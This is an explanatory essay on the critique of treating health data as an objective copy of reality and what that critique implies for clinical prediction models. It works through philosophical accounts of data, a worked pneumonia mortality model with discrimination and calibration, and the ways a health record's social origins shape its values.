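# Data as an Objective Analogue of Reality: The Critique and What It Means for Clinical Prediction Models

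## What does it mean to treat data as an objective analogue of reality?

To treat data as an objective analogue of reality is to regard them as a neutral copy of the world, which a competent analyst can read without knowing who recorded the values, about whom, or why. Hospitals, insurers and research institutes hold large stores of health data, including clinical records, trial results, genetic sequences and readings from wearable devices. Researchers and companies search these data for patterns and use them to build clinical prediction models, which are formulas or learned programs that turn facts about a patient into a probability of a present or future health outcome. Anyone who works with such data takes this or some other view of how the recorded values relate to the patients, usually without stating it.

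To treat data as an objective analogue of reality is to act as though they represent the world without any interpretation. The phrase comes from critics of this attitude. Mittelstadt and Floridi (2015) used it in *The Ethics of Big Data*, a review of 68 sources, 36 of them mainly about biomedical data. They argue that data pass through an interpretive framework at every step on the way to a finding, including extraction, cleaning, transformation, storage and analysis, "yet custodians act as though it remains an objective analogue of reality". A custodian here is any person or organisation that hosts or archives data. Out of context, the phrase can easily be mistaken for Mittelstadt and Floridi's own view.

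Their evidence that custodians think this way is thin. Of the 68 sources, only 14 touched on epistemology and only seven included empirical research, so the claim rests on their interpretation of other people's commentary. But the argument against this attitude does not depend on how common it is, and it has four steps.

1. Before anyone analyses health data on a large scale, people and the software they have set up extract values from various sources, clean them, fit them to standard categories and aggregate them.
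2. Each of these operations applies an interpretive framework, meaning a set of assumptions about which cases count as the same, which values count as errors and which details nobody will need.
3. What counts as relevant depends on the question, and the question depends on the purpose of the person asking it.
4. A user who does not know where a dataset came from and what it was for therefore cannot tell what its values mean.

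Mittelstadt and Floridi support the second step by drawing on philosophers such as Heidegger and Gadamer, for whom interpretation enters into all our dealings with the world. The step requires only that somebody decided what to keep, which is a weaker claim than any of the rival philosophical accounts of data make. Mittelstadt and Floridi also mention a distinction between "raw" physical data and interpretive social data, but they leave it open and don't base their case on it. They count biomedical data among the data that describe social reality.

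The third step is ambiguous because it involves two different purposes. In the passage on objectivity, Mittelstadt and Floridi mean the purpose of the investigation, which settles the level of detail at which an analyst should query the data. A page later, writing about context, they mean the purpose for which the data were first collected, usually to solve one limited problem. These purposes can differ in a hospital, where a clerk enters a diagnosis code for billing and a modeller uses it years later to forecast illness. The argument needs both purposes because the modeller's determines which details matter, and whether those details were recorded depends on the clerk's.

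### The claims it answered

Mittelstadt and Floridi were replying to a bolder claim. In a 2008 essay on "the end of theory", Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the magazine *Wired*, argued that large quantities of data and applied mathematics would replace every theory of human behaviour, from linguistics to sociology. He thought nobody needed to know why people do what they do, since we could now track what they do more accurately than ever before. In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, the media scholars boyd and Crawford (2012) quoted his conclusion, "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves", and rejected it.

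Anderson holds both that the measurements are faithful to reality and that explanation is unnecessary. Someone could reject the first view and keep the second. For example, an insurer can forecast next year's costs from its claims data without believing that the data accurately reflect illness. The critique of data as an objective analogue challenges the first view, so it has little bearing on modest, purely practical uses of correlations.

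*Big Data and the Little Big Bang* (Balazka and Rodighiero, 2020) traces how others took the doctrine further. In 2013, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier argued that correlation would displace the search for causes, and the journalist Ian Steadman claimed that a person no longer needs expertise to be a scientist. Balazka and Rodighiero raise three objections to the idea that data exist before any social shaping. First, turning a continuous flow of events into data means cutting it into discrete categories, which loses whatever doesn't fit them. Second, collection can never be complete, so somebody has to decide what to collect and how. Third, intermediaries control which data become available, to whom and for how long. These objections apply even before data are extracted, because people have already made choices by the time there is a record to extract.

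Few people now explicitly defend Anderson's view, but the way of thinking behind it seems to persist. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes a "theory-free ideal" that scientists rarely argue for and that shows mostly in how they describe their methods. Yu, in *A New Source of the Self?*, reports research in nine English towns and cities and finds a "presumed facticity of data" in everyday life, a tacit belief that data are a legitimate source of knowledge about oneself. A journal editorial, *What makes science successful?*, observes that in fields from genomics to economics the data now come before the question. Working in that order does not by itself mean treating data as objective, because a geneticist can begin without a hypothesis and still know exactly how the laboratory prepared the samples.

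The paper by boyd and Crawford is the closest to Mittelstadt and Floridi's critique, which acknowledges it as a source. In it, boyd and Crawford define Big Data as a combination of technology, analysis and mythology, by which they mean the widespread belief that large datasets carry an "aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". Two of their six "provocations" bear directly on the objective analogue. One is that claims to objectivity mislead, because analysts must decide which attributes to count and which to ignore, and this cleaning is already interpretation. The other is that data lose meaning outside their context. For example, mobile phone records may accurately show that a man spends more time with his colleagues than with his wife, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude from this that he is closer to his colleagues. Their examples come mostly from social media, although they name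 medicine among the fields with a stake in the matter. They also accept that some interpretations are better than others. Mittelstadt and Floridi add a similar caution in a footnote, accepting that Big Data can explain particular kinds of social phenomena.

### What aggregation loses

To describe in detail what goes missing, Mittelstadt and Floridi draw on the sociologist Lawrence Busch. His *A Dozen Ways to Get Lost in Translation* (2014) lists twelve problems of large datasets, and they use the first nine.

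| Item | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Lossiness | Simplifying and combining cases removes features that nobody can recover afterwards |
| Drift | The phenomenon, the instruments and the analysts' training change while the dataset keeps its old headings |
| Distancing | Analysts gain an overall pattern and give up close acquaintance with the cases |
| Layering | Analysts assume that the same relations hold everywhere, and strip each case of its situation |
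| Errors | Fields differ in how they find and treat errors, and later users may not know how |
| Standards | Uniform categories obscure whatever fits them badly |
| Disproportionality | Analysts discard extreme cases that may have something important in common |
| Amplification and reduction | Whatever is easy to measure gains importance, and the rest loses it |
| Narratives | One interpretation becomes the official account and crowds out others |
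| Risk | Maps and scores of risk reflect the aims of their designers and may push risk onto people least able to object |
| Experimentality | Some faults appear only after wide use |
| Ethics | Privacy, discrimination, ownership and democratic control all come into question |

Busch, following the philosopher Annemarie Mol, illustrates layering with arteriosclerosis, the hardening of the arteries. The patient experiences the disease as pain, the surgeon sees a blocked artery and the pathologist sees a stain on a slide. Fitting these together takes considerable work, and a database with a single column for the diagnosis doesn't show whether anyone has done it. Busch illustrates amplification and reduction with hospital rankings. Mortality rates dominate the rankings because they are easy to count, while differences between the populations that the hospitals serve are hidden. A hospital that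 takes in the sickest patients in its region may therefore look bad.

His example of lossiness comes from protein research. For more than a decade, researchers published measurements from mass spectrometers, instruments they use to infer which proteins a sample contains. They believed they were all following the same protocols, but each manufacturer's machines used slightly different methods and software, and researchers could not repeat experiments on a different make of machine. They had to discard much of the first decade's data. This is the strongest example in the article because the loss had a measurable consequence and because the field found a remedy. Journals began to require authors to translate their data into a form that any properly working spectrometer could reproduce.

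Disproportionality can occur in clinical data, though Busch does not give a clinical example. A data cleaner who deletes implausibly high blood test results as typing errors may be deleting results from some of the sickest patients on the ward.

Busch thinks nobody could avoid all this, because without categories there are no cases to count, and every scientific paper simplifies, including his own. The trouble begins when people forget the simplification and treat the results as plain facts. The simplification is easy to forget because the people who choose the categories and decide what to do about missing values are often not the people who analyse the data. He also says it is unclear how much each of the twelve problems affects any given dataset.

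That admission leaves a gap in the argument. Every dataset involves interpretation, and some predictions from datasets are excellent, so interpretation alone cannot make a prediction wrong. If a hospital's nurses round every blood pressure reading to the nearest ten, the record differs from the patients' true pressures in a way that the dataset does not mention. A model trained on the rounded readings may still predict very well, since next year's nurses will round in the same way. To show that a prediction is wrong, a critic has to identify something about how the data were produced and show that it shifts predictions for the intended use. Mittelstadt and Floridi come closest when they write that, if nobody checks automatically processed data, their variable quality undermines the justification for acting on them. But this claim is about justification, and an unjustified prediction can still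 be correct.

### A prediction model and the terms for judging it

A simple model makes it easier to say what a wrong prediction would be. Suppose that a hospital wants to estimate, when an adult arrives with pneumonia, the probability that the patient will die within 30 days. The model has three predictors, the recorded facts that go into it: age in years, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) in mmHg, and the level of urea in the blood in mmol/L, which tends to rise when the kidneys are struggling. A common form for such a model is logistic regression:

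z = −5 + 0.05 × age − 0.02 × blood pressure + 0.1 × urea

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The numbers here are invented. For an 80-year-old with a pressure of 95 and a urea of 12, z is −1.7 and the probability is about 15%. For a 50-year-old with a pressure of 130 and a urea of 5, the probability is about 1%. Doctors already use a similar tool for pneumonia, the CURB-65 score. *The Usefulness of Confusion, Urea, Respiratory Rate, and Shock Index* describes how it combines confusion, urea above 7 mmol/L, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age.

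The model's builders get the numbers in the formula from training data, the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The target is what the hospital wants to predict, here death within 30 days. The outcome label is the recorded value that stands for the target, here a yes or no in each patient's file. The two can differ even in this simple case. If a hospital records only the deaths on its own wards, a man who went home and died there on day 20 will be labeled a survivor. An algorithm adjusts the formula until its probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The formula will look too accurate on the patients used to fit it, so the builders check it on test data, the records of other patients. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models in gallbladder surgery, states that a random split of one hospital's patients gives only internal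 validation, whatever name it is given. External validation needs patients from another place or time.

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, found a consensus that testing must examine at least discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). If the outcome is death, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted probability of death than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For example, a model might have given predictions of 30% and 10% to two patients who died, and 20%, 5% and 2% to three who survived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with a survivor, and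 the model ranks five of those pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom the model assigns a 15% risk of death, about 15 in 100 should die. A simple overall check is to divide the number of observed deaths by the number expected. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated model would not change the ranking or the AUC, but twice as many patients would die as the model predicted.

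The choice of patients can change such scores a good deal. *Development and validation of a new scoring system for prognostic prediction* reports an AUC of 0.672 for CURB-65 among hospital patients aged 65 and over with pneumonia, against 0.809 for CHUBA, a new score designed for that age group. Its developers derived CHUBA from 872 patients and confirmed it in a separate cohort of 1,158.

Validity and reliability connect these measures to the critique. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a prediction as a statement about the target, for its intended use. The pneumonia model might be valid for telling a family how much danger the patient is in but not for choosing who should get an intensive care bed, since a high risk of death does not show that intensive care would lower it. Reliability is how consistent a measurement or prediction stays when something that should not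 matter changes. If one nurse measures the 80-year-old's blood pressure as 95 and another measures it as 115 a minute later, the predicted risk falls from about 15% to about 11% although the patient is no better. The spectrometers in Busch's example were unreliable in this sense.

To treat data as an objective analogue of reality is to assume that the recorded values and labels don't need to be examined themselves. Discrimination and calibration can't test this assumption on their own, because both compare predictions with the recorded labels. If a hospital doesn't record deaths that happen at home, the test data will usually omit them too.

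### The critique in a clinical case

A commentary in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, *Is It Ethical to Use Prognostic Estimates from Machine Learning* (Martinez-Martin, Dunn and Roberts, 2018), came close to applying the critique to clinical prediction. It discusses a fictional psychiatrist, Dr K, who wants to try a published model on patients with a first episode of psychosis. Its developers trained the model with machine learning on a large database of patients from several European sites. The model uses facts such as sex, occupational status and past episodes of depression to predict whether a patient will have a good or a poor outcome a year later, and it is right about 75% of the time. It also indicates that patients with a poor prognosis do better on two drugs, amisulpride and olanzapine.

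Martinez-Martin and her co-authors make only part of this critique. They do not mention an objective analogue or cite Mittelstadt and Floridi. They note that people often present machine learning as more objective than human judgment, but argue that faulty data produce flawed analyses and that algorithms can reinforce biases already in the data. They say clinicians who use these systems will need to learn about the underlying datasets.

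They are most useful for suggesting how a dataset's origin could make a prediction wrong. Psychiatric practice and social support may differ between the European sites and Dr K's hospital, so a model fitted to European conditions may be inaccurate at the hospital. They also distinguish statistical validation, which the model has passed, from validation as a clinical intervention that improves outcomes, which it has not. And doctors who act on the predictions change the care that patients receive, which the model's original analysis may not allow for.

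They describe one interpretive step without criticising it. The outcome label comes from the Global Assessment of Function, a scale of how well a person is coping, which the model's developers cut at 65. The label "poor" therefore covers both a patient who scores 64, who may have moderate difficulties at work, and a patient who scores 5, who may be persistently suicidal. A family that hears a prediction of a "poor" outcome learns much less than the word suggests, however accurate the model is.

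Martinez-Martin and colleagues argue that nobody knows whether the model would fail on Dr K's ward. They recommend calibration, by which they mean adapting the model to local conditions and correcting for error and bias, a broader sense than agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They think that calibration, done properly, could even make care less biased. Because the model is a "black box", its designers probably cannot say in advance which variables need attention, so the hospital would have to collect data from its own patients to find out.

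## If data are not a mirror of the world, what are they?

Philosophers of science have given several accounts of what data are, if not a neutral copy of the world. Which account is right affects what can go wrong when a hospital like Dr K's adopts a model fitted to other people's records. One blood pressure reading is enough to compare them. A nurse wraps a cuff around the arm of the 80-year-old with pneumonia, reads off the systolic pressure and writes 95 in the chart.

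On the view that Mittelstadt and Floridi criticise, the 95 simply is the patient's blood pressure. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, call this the mirror view and object that it leaves little room for data to misinform. They quote the biologist Robert Rosen, who thought that reducing a natural phenomenon to one number was as far as abstraction could go. Blood pressure changes from one heartbeat to the next, usually falls during sleep and often differs between the two arms, but the chart has only one figure, taken from one arm at one moment.

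### The reading as a representation

A more careful position is that data represent facts. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli rejects this position, but in *What distinguishes data from models?* (2019) she describes it as the view that each item of data has a fixed content that doesn't depend on who uses it or what they believe. On this view, researchers can misread data by choosing the wrong statistical method, but the data remain a sound source. Potiron, in *Different Kinds of Data*, connects the position to the logical empiricists of the early twentieth century, for whom the purpose of data was to test theories. A scientist worked out what someone should observe if a theory were true and compared this with reports of what people did observe. On this view, the 95 represents the fact that the patient's systolic pressure was 95 mmHg when the nurse took it, and a doctor can use it to test the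 hypothesis that the patient is going into shock.

Unlike a piece of reality, a representation can be inaccurate. Bokulich and Parker, who also regard data as representations, use a dartboard to explain three ways a representation can fall short. Accuracy is how close the dart lands to the bullseye, resolution is how thin its point is, and precision is how tightly repeated throws cluster. A blood pressure cuff that always reads 10 mmHg too low is inaccurate but may be precise. A nurse who rounds the readings to the nearest ten lowers their resolution.

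If the content of a reading is fixed, moving it to another hospital does no harm, and any mistake must come from the original measurement or the later analysis. The philosopher Patrick Suppes came close to saying this in 1962. He argued that scientists compare their theories with a "model of the data", a cleaned and statistically processed version, and that once data are in this standard form, only formal questions remain about how to evaluate them. Leonelli objects that this makes all the earlier processing decisions irrelevant to interpretation. For the pneumonia model, Suppes's view would mean that once the 95 is in the column headed "systolic", nobody needs to ask how it got there.

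Another philosopher, Bas van Fraassen, holds that once a scientist accepts a graph of a deer population as her own representation, asking whether a theory fits the graph is, for her, the same as asking whether it fits the deer. Bokulich and Parker reply that scientists routinely distinguish the two questions, for instance when they estimate the error in their own data. Doctors do the same. One who sees a worrying reading of 95 in the chart of a patient who is sitting up and chatting will probably measure again.

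### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, explain what the doctor is doing. They distinguish data, which people can observe, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that people infer from data. Their main example is the melting point of lead, about 327°C, which people infer from a series of thermometer readings rather than observe. The readings differ slightly even when the equipment works well. If the errors are independent, similar in size, equally likely to be positive or negative, and additive, the readings will roughly follow a normal distribution and their mean will be a good estimate of the melting point. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327°C, but not why the thermometer showed a particular value on a particular occasion, because that also depended on the purity of the sample, the position of the thermometer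 and the attention of the observer.

Suppose the nurse takes five readings and gets 95, 101, 98, 104 and 97. The mean is 99. The standard error, which indicates how far the mean of so few readings may stray by chance, is about 1.6. The phenomenon is the patient's underlying pressure that afternoon, and 99 is a better estimate of it than 95. But the calculation assumes no systematic error. If the cuff is too small for her arm, all five readings will tend to be too high, and the standard error will not reflect this.

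Researchers can also make subtler mistakes about phenomena. Woodward (1989) lists failure to control for confounding factors, errors in statistical analysis, and instrument artefacts. A nurse who writes 59 instead of 95 has made a mistake about data. But a researcher with 10,000 correct charts can still be mistaken about a phenomenon, for example by concluding that low blood pressure makes pneumonia deadlier, when in fact frail patients tend to have low pressure and also tend to die.

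Bogen and Woodward call data "idiosyncratic to particular experimental contexts", which explains what can go wrong when people use data outside the context that produced them. A blood pressure reading results from both the patient's pressure and many local causes, and a modeller who receives only the number can't separate the two. The remedy is to look for the same phenomenon with a different kind of measurement. In 1973 physicists at the European laboratory CERN detected weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles, in about 100 of some 290,000 photographs. An American laboratory found them in the records of electronic detectors, a different kind of data. A doctor who doubts a cuff reading can likewise measure the pressure through a tube in the artery.

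Some clinical categories might fail the same test. Bogen and Woodward say that scientists should suspect an artefact if a supposed phenomenon shows up in only one specialised body of data or varies greatly with the method of detection. Blood pressure passes, but the "poor outcome" in Dr K's model might not, since it is defined as a score below 65 on one scale.

### Evidence that travels

Leonelli's relational view defines data by what people do with them. In her book *Data-Centric Biology* (2016), which Potiron quotes, data are products of research that people treat as potential evidence for claims about phenomena and put in a form others can pass around and analyse. Her *Data Governance is Key to Interpretation* (2019) has a broader wording, which covers any object that people treat as potential or actual evidence in a way that others can scrutinise. This can include a nurse's note, which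 isn't strictly a product of research. A blood pressure reading that the nurse remembers for ten seconds and forgets is not data on this view, but one she writes down can be. The written reading can be evidence for several things. It bears on whether the patient is in shock, but a technician might use a month of such readings to find a faulty cuff, and an auditor might use them to see how often nurses round to the nearest five.

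The record can still be evidence for only some things. Leonelli studied a Welsh laboratory that photographed plants to investigate their roots. The images could also serve a study of photographic technique unrelated to plants. But the researchers took photographs only twice a day, so the images could not support detailed claims about how leaves develop over 24 hours. Leonelli uses the term "evidential space" for the range of phenomena that data can plausibly bear on. A ward that measures blood pressure only at eight in the morning and eight in the evening also narrows this space, because its readings cannot support detailed claims about how blood pressure changes overnight.

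On this account, a judgement that data are of good quality may not hold when they move to a new setting. People also reformat and select data along the way, often without documenting it. For example, a hospital's software might accept any systolic pressure between 50 and 250 mmHg. This check catches many typing errors, but it does not show whether the readings are accurate enough to study a drug that lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg.

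Critics object to defining data by their use because a dataset would then become a different thing whenever its user changed. The physicist Robert Millikan published only some of his oil-drop measurements when he determined the charge of the electron. Decades later, Allan Franklin went back to the notebooks to see what difference the unpublished measurements would have made. Franklin's question differed from Millikan's, but his work makes sense only if he was examining the same data that Millikan had recorded.

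Leonelli invites the objection when she says that it is meaningless to ask in the abstract which objects count as data. But her definition requires only *potential* evidence, and a record remains potential evidence when a new user brings a new question. She also accepts that the physical world strongly constrains what data are like. The sensible reading is that the record stays the same while the claims it supports change with the user's question, background knowledge and methods. The 95 is the same entry for the doctor and the auditor. A modeller who obtains the file gets the entry, but has to work out again what it is evidence for.

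### Constructed or arbitrary?

Other critics say that data are constructed. Sætra (2018), in *Science as a Vocation in the Era of Big Data*, approvingly cites the geographer Trevor Barnes, who says that "numbers are never innocent" and emerge only from particular institutions, with their political agendas and vested interests. A stronger version of this idea, which Sætra does not need, is that the categories people use to record things create those things.

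For some categories the strong version is nearly right. If a committee lowers the threshold for hypertension from a systolic pressure of 140 to 130, a man whose pressure is steady at 135 now has hypertension, although nothing in his body has changed. If one country adopts the new threshold and its neighbour doesn't, a database that merges their diagnoses will show a difference in health that comes partly from the different thresholds. On this reading, the danger in moving data is that people keep using a category where the institution that gave it meaning is absent.

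But his reading of 135 came partly from the pressure in his artery, which the committee did not set. An inflated cuff stops blood flow in the arm, and as the cuff deflates, blood flows again once the pressure in the artery exceeds the pressure in the cuff. People invented the cuff and the millimetre of mercury, but the nurse who uses them can't choose the result. Bokulich and Parker similarly accept that researchers construct data through a process of inquiry, but reject the more radical view that scientists freely choose what data contain.

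The philosopher James McAllister makes a subtler case for arbitrariness. According to Leonelli, he argues that many equally plausible patterns fit any dataset, so which one a researcher picks out as the phenomenon depends largely on the researcher's theory. Leonelli takes a position between McAllister's and Bogen and Woodward's, holding that researchers' commitments shape the choice but the conditions of data production limit it. In clinical prediction, data from new patients limit it further, because most of the curves that fit last year's readings will fail on next year's.

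The causal reply has limits too. Leonelli points out that the world is never the only cause of a reading, since instruments and surroundings also contribute. Bokulich and Parker give the example of a rain gauge, which collects too little when the wind blows. A meteorologist who knows the wind speed can correct the reading to estimate the rainfall, and one who knows the rainfall can use the same reading to estimate the wind speed. So knowing that something in the world caused the reading doesn't settle which cause it is evidence of.

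Calibration against a reference instrument provides much of the remaining limit on how blood pressure readings can be interpreted. A technician can connect the cuff to a standard gauge and measure its error. No such gauge exists for the scale of functioning in Dr K's model. Clinicians can check whether they agree with one another, but they can agree and still be wrong. So calibration limits interpretation much more in some columns of a health record than in others.

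### Why automatic readings look neutral

Many hospital monitors now inflate the cuff on a schedule and store the reading themselves, so no nurse can round it or forget to write it down. These readings meet an ideal that the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call mechanical objectivity, which means following rules without personal judgement. In a passage quoted in Schenk's *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (2025), they write that a human observer needs "iron self-discipline" to achieve what a machine achieves "willy-nilly". The ideal also affected moral judgements in Schenk's survey experiment with 793 students in Switzerland, changing how permissible they found the use of AI to decide criminal cases. Students' views about courts may not carry over to patients' views about hospitals.

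Sætra thinks that Big Data is better at this kind of objectivity, and also at what Daston calls aperspectival objectivity, which is independence from any one person's point of view. This is a real gain, because two nurses may disagree about a reading, and a monitor removes that source of variation.

The monitor can still be wrong. Schenk distinguishes mechanical objectivity from freedom from bias and from correctness, noting that an algorithm can apply its rules perfectly and still discriminate or make bad predictions. A monitor with the wrong size of cuff repeats the same error every hour. People also decided, before the first reading, which cuff to attach, how often to measure and which values to discard as disturbances. A long column of regular figures shows no sign of these decisions, so a modeller can easily think there were none.

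### Selected, interpreted and false

Critics of Big Data often conflate the claims that data are selected, that they are interpreted and that they are false. All three could apply to the patient's chart. The data are selected because ward staff recorded her blood pressure but not how far she could walk the week before. They are interpreted because the nurse took the gauge reading to be her resting pressure, and a doctor may take it as a sign of shock. The blood pressure entry is false if it gives 95 when her pressure was 115.

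None of these claims implies the others. Leaving out how far she could walk doesn't make anything in the chart false, and a recording error can put a false number into a carefully designed dataset. Interpretation can even make data more accurate. In Bokulich and Parker's example, a gauge shows 35 mm of rain, and correcting for wind gives 41 mm, which is closer to the true amount, though it may be slightly too high. *Data, Text & Simulation*, a post on the philosophy blog Extinct, describes Bokulich's related distinction between purity (how little the data have been processed) and fidelity (how truly they represent the phenomenon). Very pure fossil data are unreliable because they keep all the biases of the fossil record.

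Mittelstadt and Floridi's argument depends on data being selected and interpreted, and on the premise that a user who doesn't know how this was done can't tell what the values mean. It doesn't depend on the data being false. Claiming that they are would make the argument easy to refute, because many entries in a hospital's files are correct.

Correct entries can still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a clinic on the third floor of a building without a lift measures blood pressure as soon as patients arrive. Every reading is accurate, but a researcher who takes the average as the patients' resting pressure will get a figure that is too high, because the patients have just climbed the stairs. As Woodward's distinction would suggest, the mistake is in the claim about the phenomenon, so checking each entry would not reveal it. The same readings might work well for comparing this year's patients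 with last year's, who climbed the same stairs.

### Adequate for what?

The clinic's data are therefore good for one use and bad for another, and this is the core of Bokulich and Parker's proposal. They hold that people should judge data by their adequacy for a particular purpose, an approach that Parker had earlier applied to scientific models. They define two kinds of adequacy:

- Data are adequate *in an instance* if a given user, using them in a given way, would achieve the purpose or would be very likely to.
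- Data are adequate *given resources* if the user has the information, tools and skills for some coherent way of achieving it.

A meteorologist who adds up her weekly rain gauge readings might come within 8% of the true annual rainfall. That year's total is adequate if she needs to be within 10%, but not if she needs to be within 5%. If she also has good wind records and a reliable equation for how much rain the gauge misses because of wind, the same readings may be adequate for the stricter purpose.

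Suppose the patient's cuff reads 10 mmHg too low, so her true pressure is 105 when the chart says 95. A clinician reading the chart would correctly conclude that her pressure is above 80 but wrongly conclude that it is below 100. The clinician could also tell whether her pressure had fallen since last night, provided the nurse used the same cuff. Bokulich and Parker make a similar point about dating the extinction of the dinosaurs. A method that misdates both the extinction and an asteroid impact by the same few million years can still show whether they coincided.

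If the hospital's technician has a note of the 10 mmHg error, the readings are also adequate for stricter purposes, because anyone with the note can correct them. But when the hospital sends its dataset to a modeller, the note may stay behind in a maintenance file. The same readings are then inadequate for a purpose they could have served in the hospital. This explanation of what goes wrong when data are shared is more exact than the warning that data lose their context.

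Suppose that the pneumonia model's formula is correct for true pressures, but every cuff at the hospital supplying the training data reads 10 mmHg too low. Fitting will give a constant of −5.2 instead of −5, which cancels the error, so predictions at that hospital will be as good as with accurate cuffs. At a hospital with accurate cuffs, every z will be 0.2 too low. An 80-year-old with a urea of 12 and a true pressure of 95 will get a risk of 13% instead of 15%. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't either, but the model will predict too few deaths. If only some cuffs at the first hospital read low, a single constant can't cancel the error, and the ranking will probably get worse too.

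Whether this matters depends on the intended use. Suppose the second hospital gives a monitored bed to anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. It will wrongly deny one to patients whose predicted risk should have been between 10% and about 12%. Someone can compare the cuffs at the two hospitals, correct the constant and count these patients.

The other accounts explain why there might be a problem, but none provides a way to judge how large an error is too large. Adequacy for purpose does, once somebody has named the decision and how much error is acceptable for it. The purpose has to be specific, as Bokulich and Parker intend, because "improving care" is too vague to check the data against. This view also differs from the pragmatist claim that whatever works is true, since the reading of 35 mm remains an underestimate even when it correctly shows that more than 10 mm fell.

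Wallis (2026) raises the most recent objection in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using an example from microbiome research, the study of communities of microbes. Wallis argues that when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them, adequacy for purpose may not be a good tool for evaluating the data. This separation is normal in medicine. The nurse can't judge whether her readings suit a model that nobody has thought of yet, and the modeller has never seen the blood pressure cuffs. Whether the readings are adequate can still be determined, but neither of them can do it alone. It helps if the hospital keeps the cuffs' calibration records with the readings and sends the modeller both.

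## What does a health record register besides the patient's condition?

Every entry in a health record follows from decisions, some by the patient and some by the staff, and illness explains only part of them. The rest comes from the data's social origin, meaning the people, institutions, incentives and access to care that determined what went into the record, and about whom. A modeller can use a cuff's calibration record to work out how far off a blood pressure reading may be, but not why the nurse took it or why the patient was in hospital. The 80-year-old woman with pneumonia entered the hospital's database only after several such decisions.

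### From symptom to database row

A health record also reflects whether and when the patient sought care. Suppose a patient with an infection has been coughing for four days when she goes to the hospital. Her urea level on arrival depends on the delay as well as on the infection. If her daughter had lived nearby, she might have gone on the second day, and the database would show a milder case. If she had worried about the bill, she might have stayed at home, and the database would have no record of the illness. Such delays are common in the United States. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) reports that, among 134,513 participants in All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, 42.9% had had trouble affording care in the previous year and 34.6% had delayed it, for reasons that included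 nervousness and not being able to take time off work. The participants were volunteers, so the national figures may differ.

A hospital's record of a patient's past depends on where she has been treated. If a clinic across town looks after her heart failure, the hospital's database may show no heart disease. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, warn that data from a single site can miss critical events for this reason. Keeping only the patients with plenty of data tends to select sicker ones. In a study of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that those in class 4 of the scale anaesthetists use for physical health had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest.

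A doctor then decides which tests to order, such as one for lactate, which tends to build up in the blood when the tissues get too little oxygen. The decision depends on how ill the patient looks, but also on the hospital's protocol, the doctor's habits and whether the laboratory runs the test at night.

The record also depends on how the physician writes the note. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient encounters. The observers could corroborate only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the physicians documented asking about, and 53.2% of the body systems they documented examining. Nine trainees is a small sample, and an observer may miss a quick look at a patient's skin, but the gap is large.

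Notes also leave things out. In *Making Symptoms Visible*, a study of children with cancer, the medical record mentioned severe pain for only 22% of the children's reports of it from home and 62.5% of those from hospital. The clinical team did not see these reports at the time. Staff also know things that are not in the database. *Big Data and the Study of Social Inequalities in Health* (Delpierre and Kelly-Irving, 2018) cites sociological research showing that much of what staff need to know for care still circulates in written form after a hospital has computerised.

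Finally, a health record registers how the illness was coded. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the date on a diabetes code is the date of the doctor's diagnosis, not the date when the disease began. They add that reimbursement policy may influence a billing code more than the original reason for the visit does. They also cite a study in which new diagnoses related to depression rose sharply when medical practices had financial incentives to look for it. A modeller who didn't know about the incentives could mistake this for a rise in depression itself.

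Even so, records probably register more than the habits of hospitals. *Big data from electronic health records* (Hemingway, Asselbergs and colleagues, 2017) describes a comparison of heart attack survivors in the United States, Sweden, France and England, whose hospitals used different versions of the disease codes. For 12 risk factors, the relative risks of later events were consistent across the countries. Such consistency would be unlikely if the records did not reflect something about the patients' hearts.

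### When the existence of a value is information

A lactate result in the woman's row shows how much lactate was in her blood and that a doctor thought it worth measuring. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) defines informative presence as when the presence or absence of a patient's data carries information about the patient's health, and informative observation as when the timing or frequency of measurements does. For example, a nurse who measures blood pressure every ten minutes is probably worried about the patient, whatever the readings are.

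Statisticians speak of informative missingness when a value's absence carries information. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from general practitioners' files. Many files contain no cholesterol measurement, probably because the doctor saw no need for one. A patient without a measurement may therefore have a better outlook than one whose cholesterol was measured, even if it was low. Sisk and colleagues would not call this value missing in the ordinary sense, because nobody intended to collect it.

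A modeller can include this information by adding a variable for whether a test was done, often called a missing indicator. In a logistic regression it looks like this:

z = a + b × lactate + c × untested

"Untested" is 1 for a patient without a lactate result and 0 for everyone else. The formula still needs a lactate value for untested patients, so the modeller fills in a fixed number such as 0 or the average. If doctors mostly test the patients they worry about, the fitted c will usually give untested patients a lower predicted risk.

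### Orders against results in two Boston hospitals

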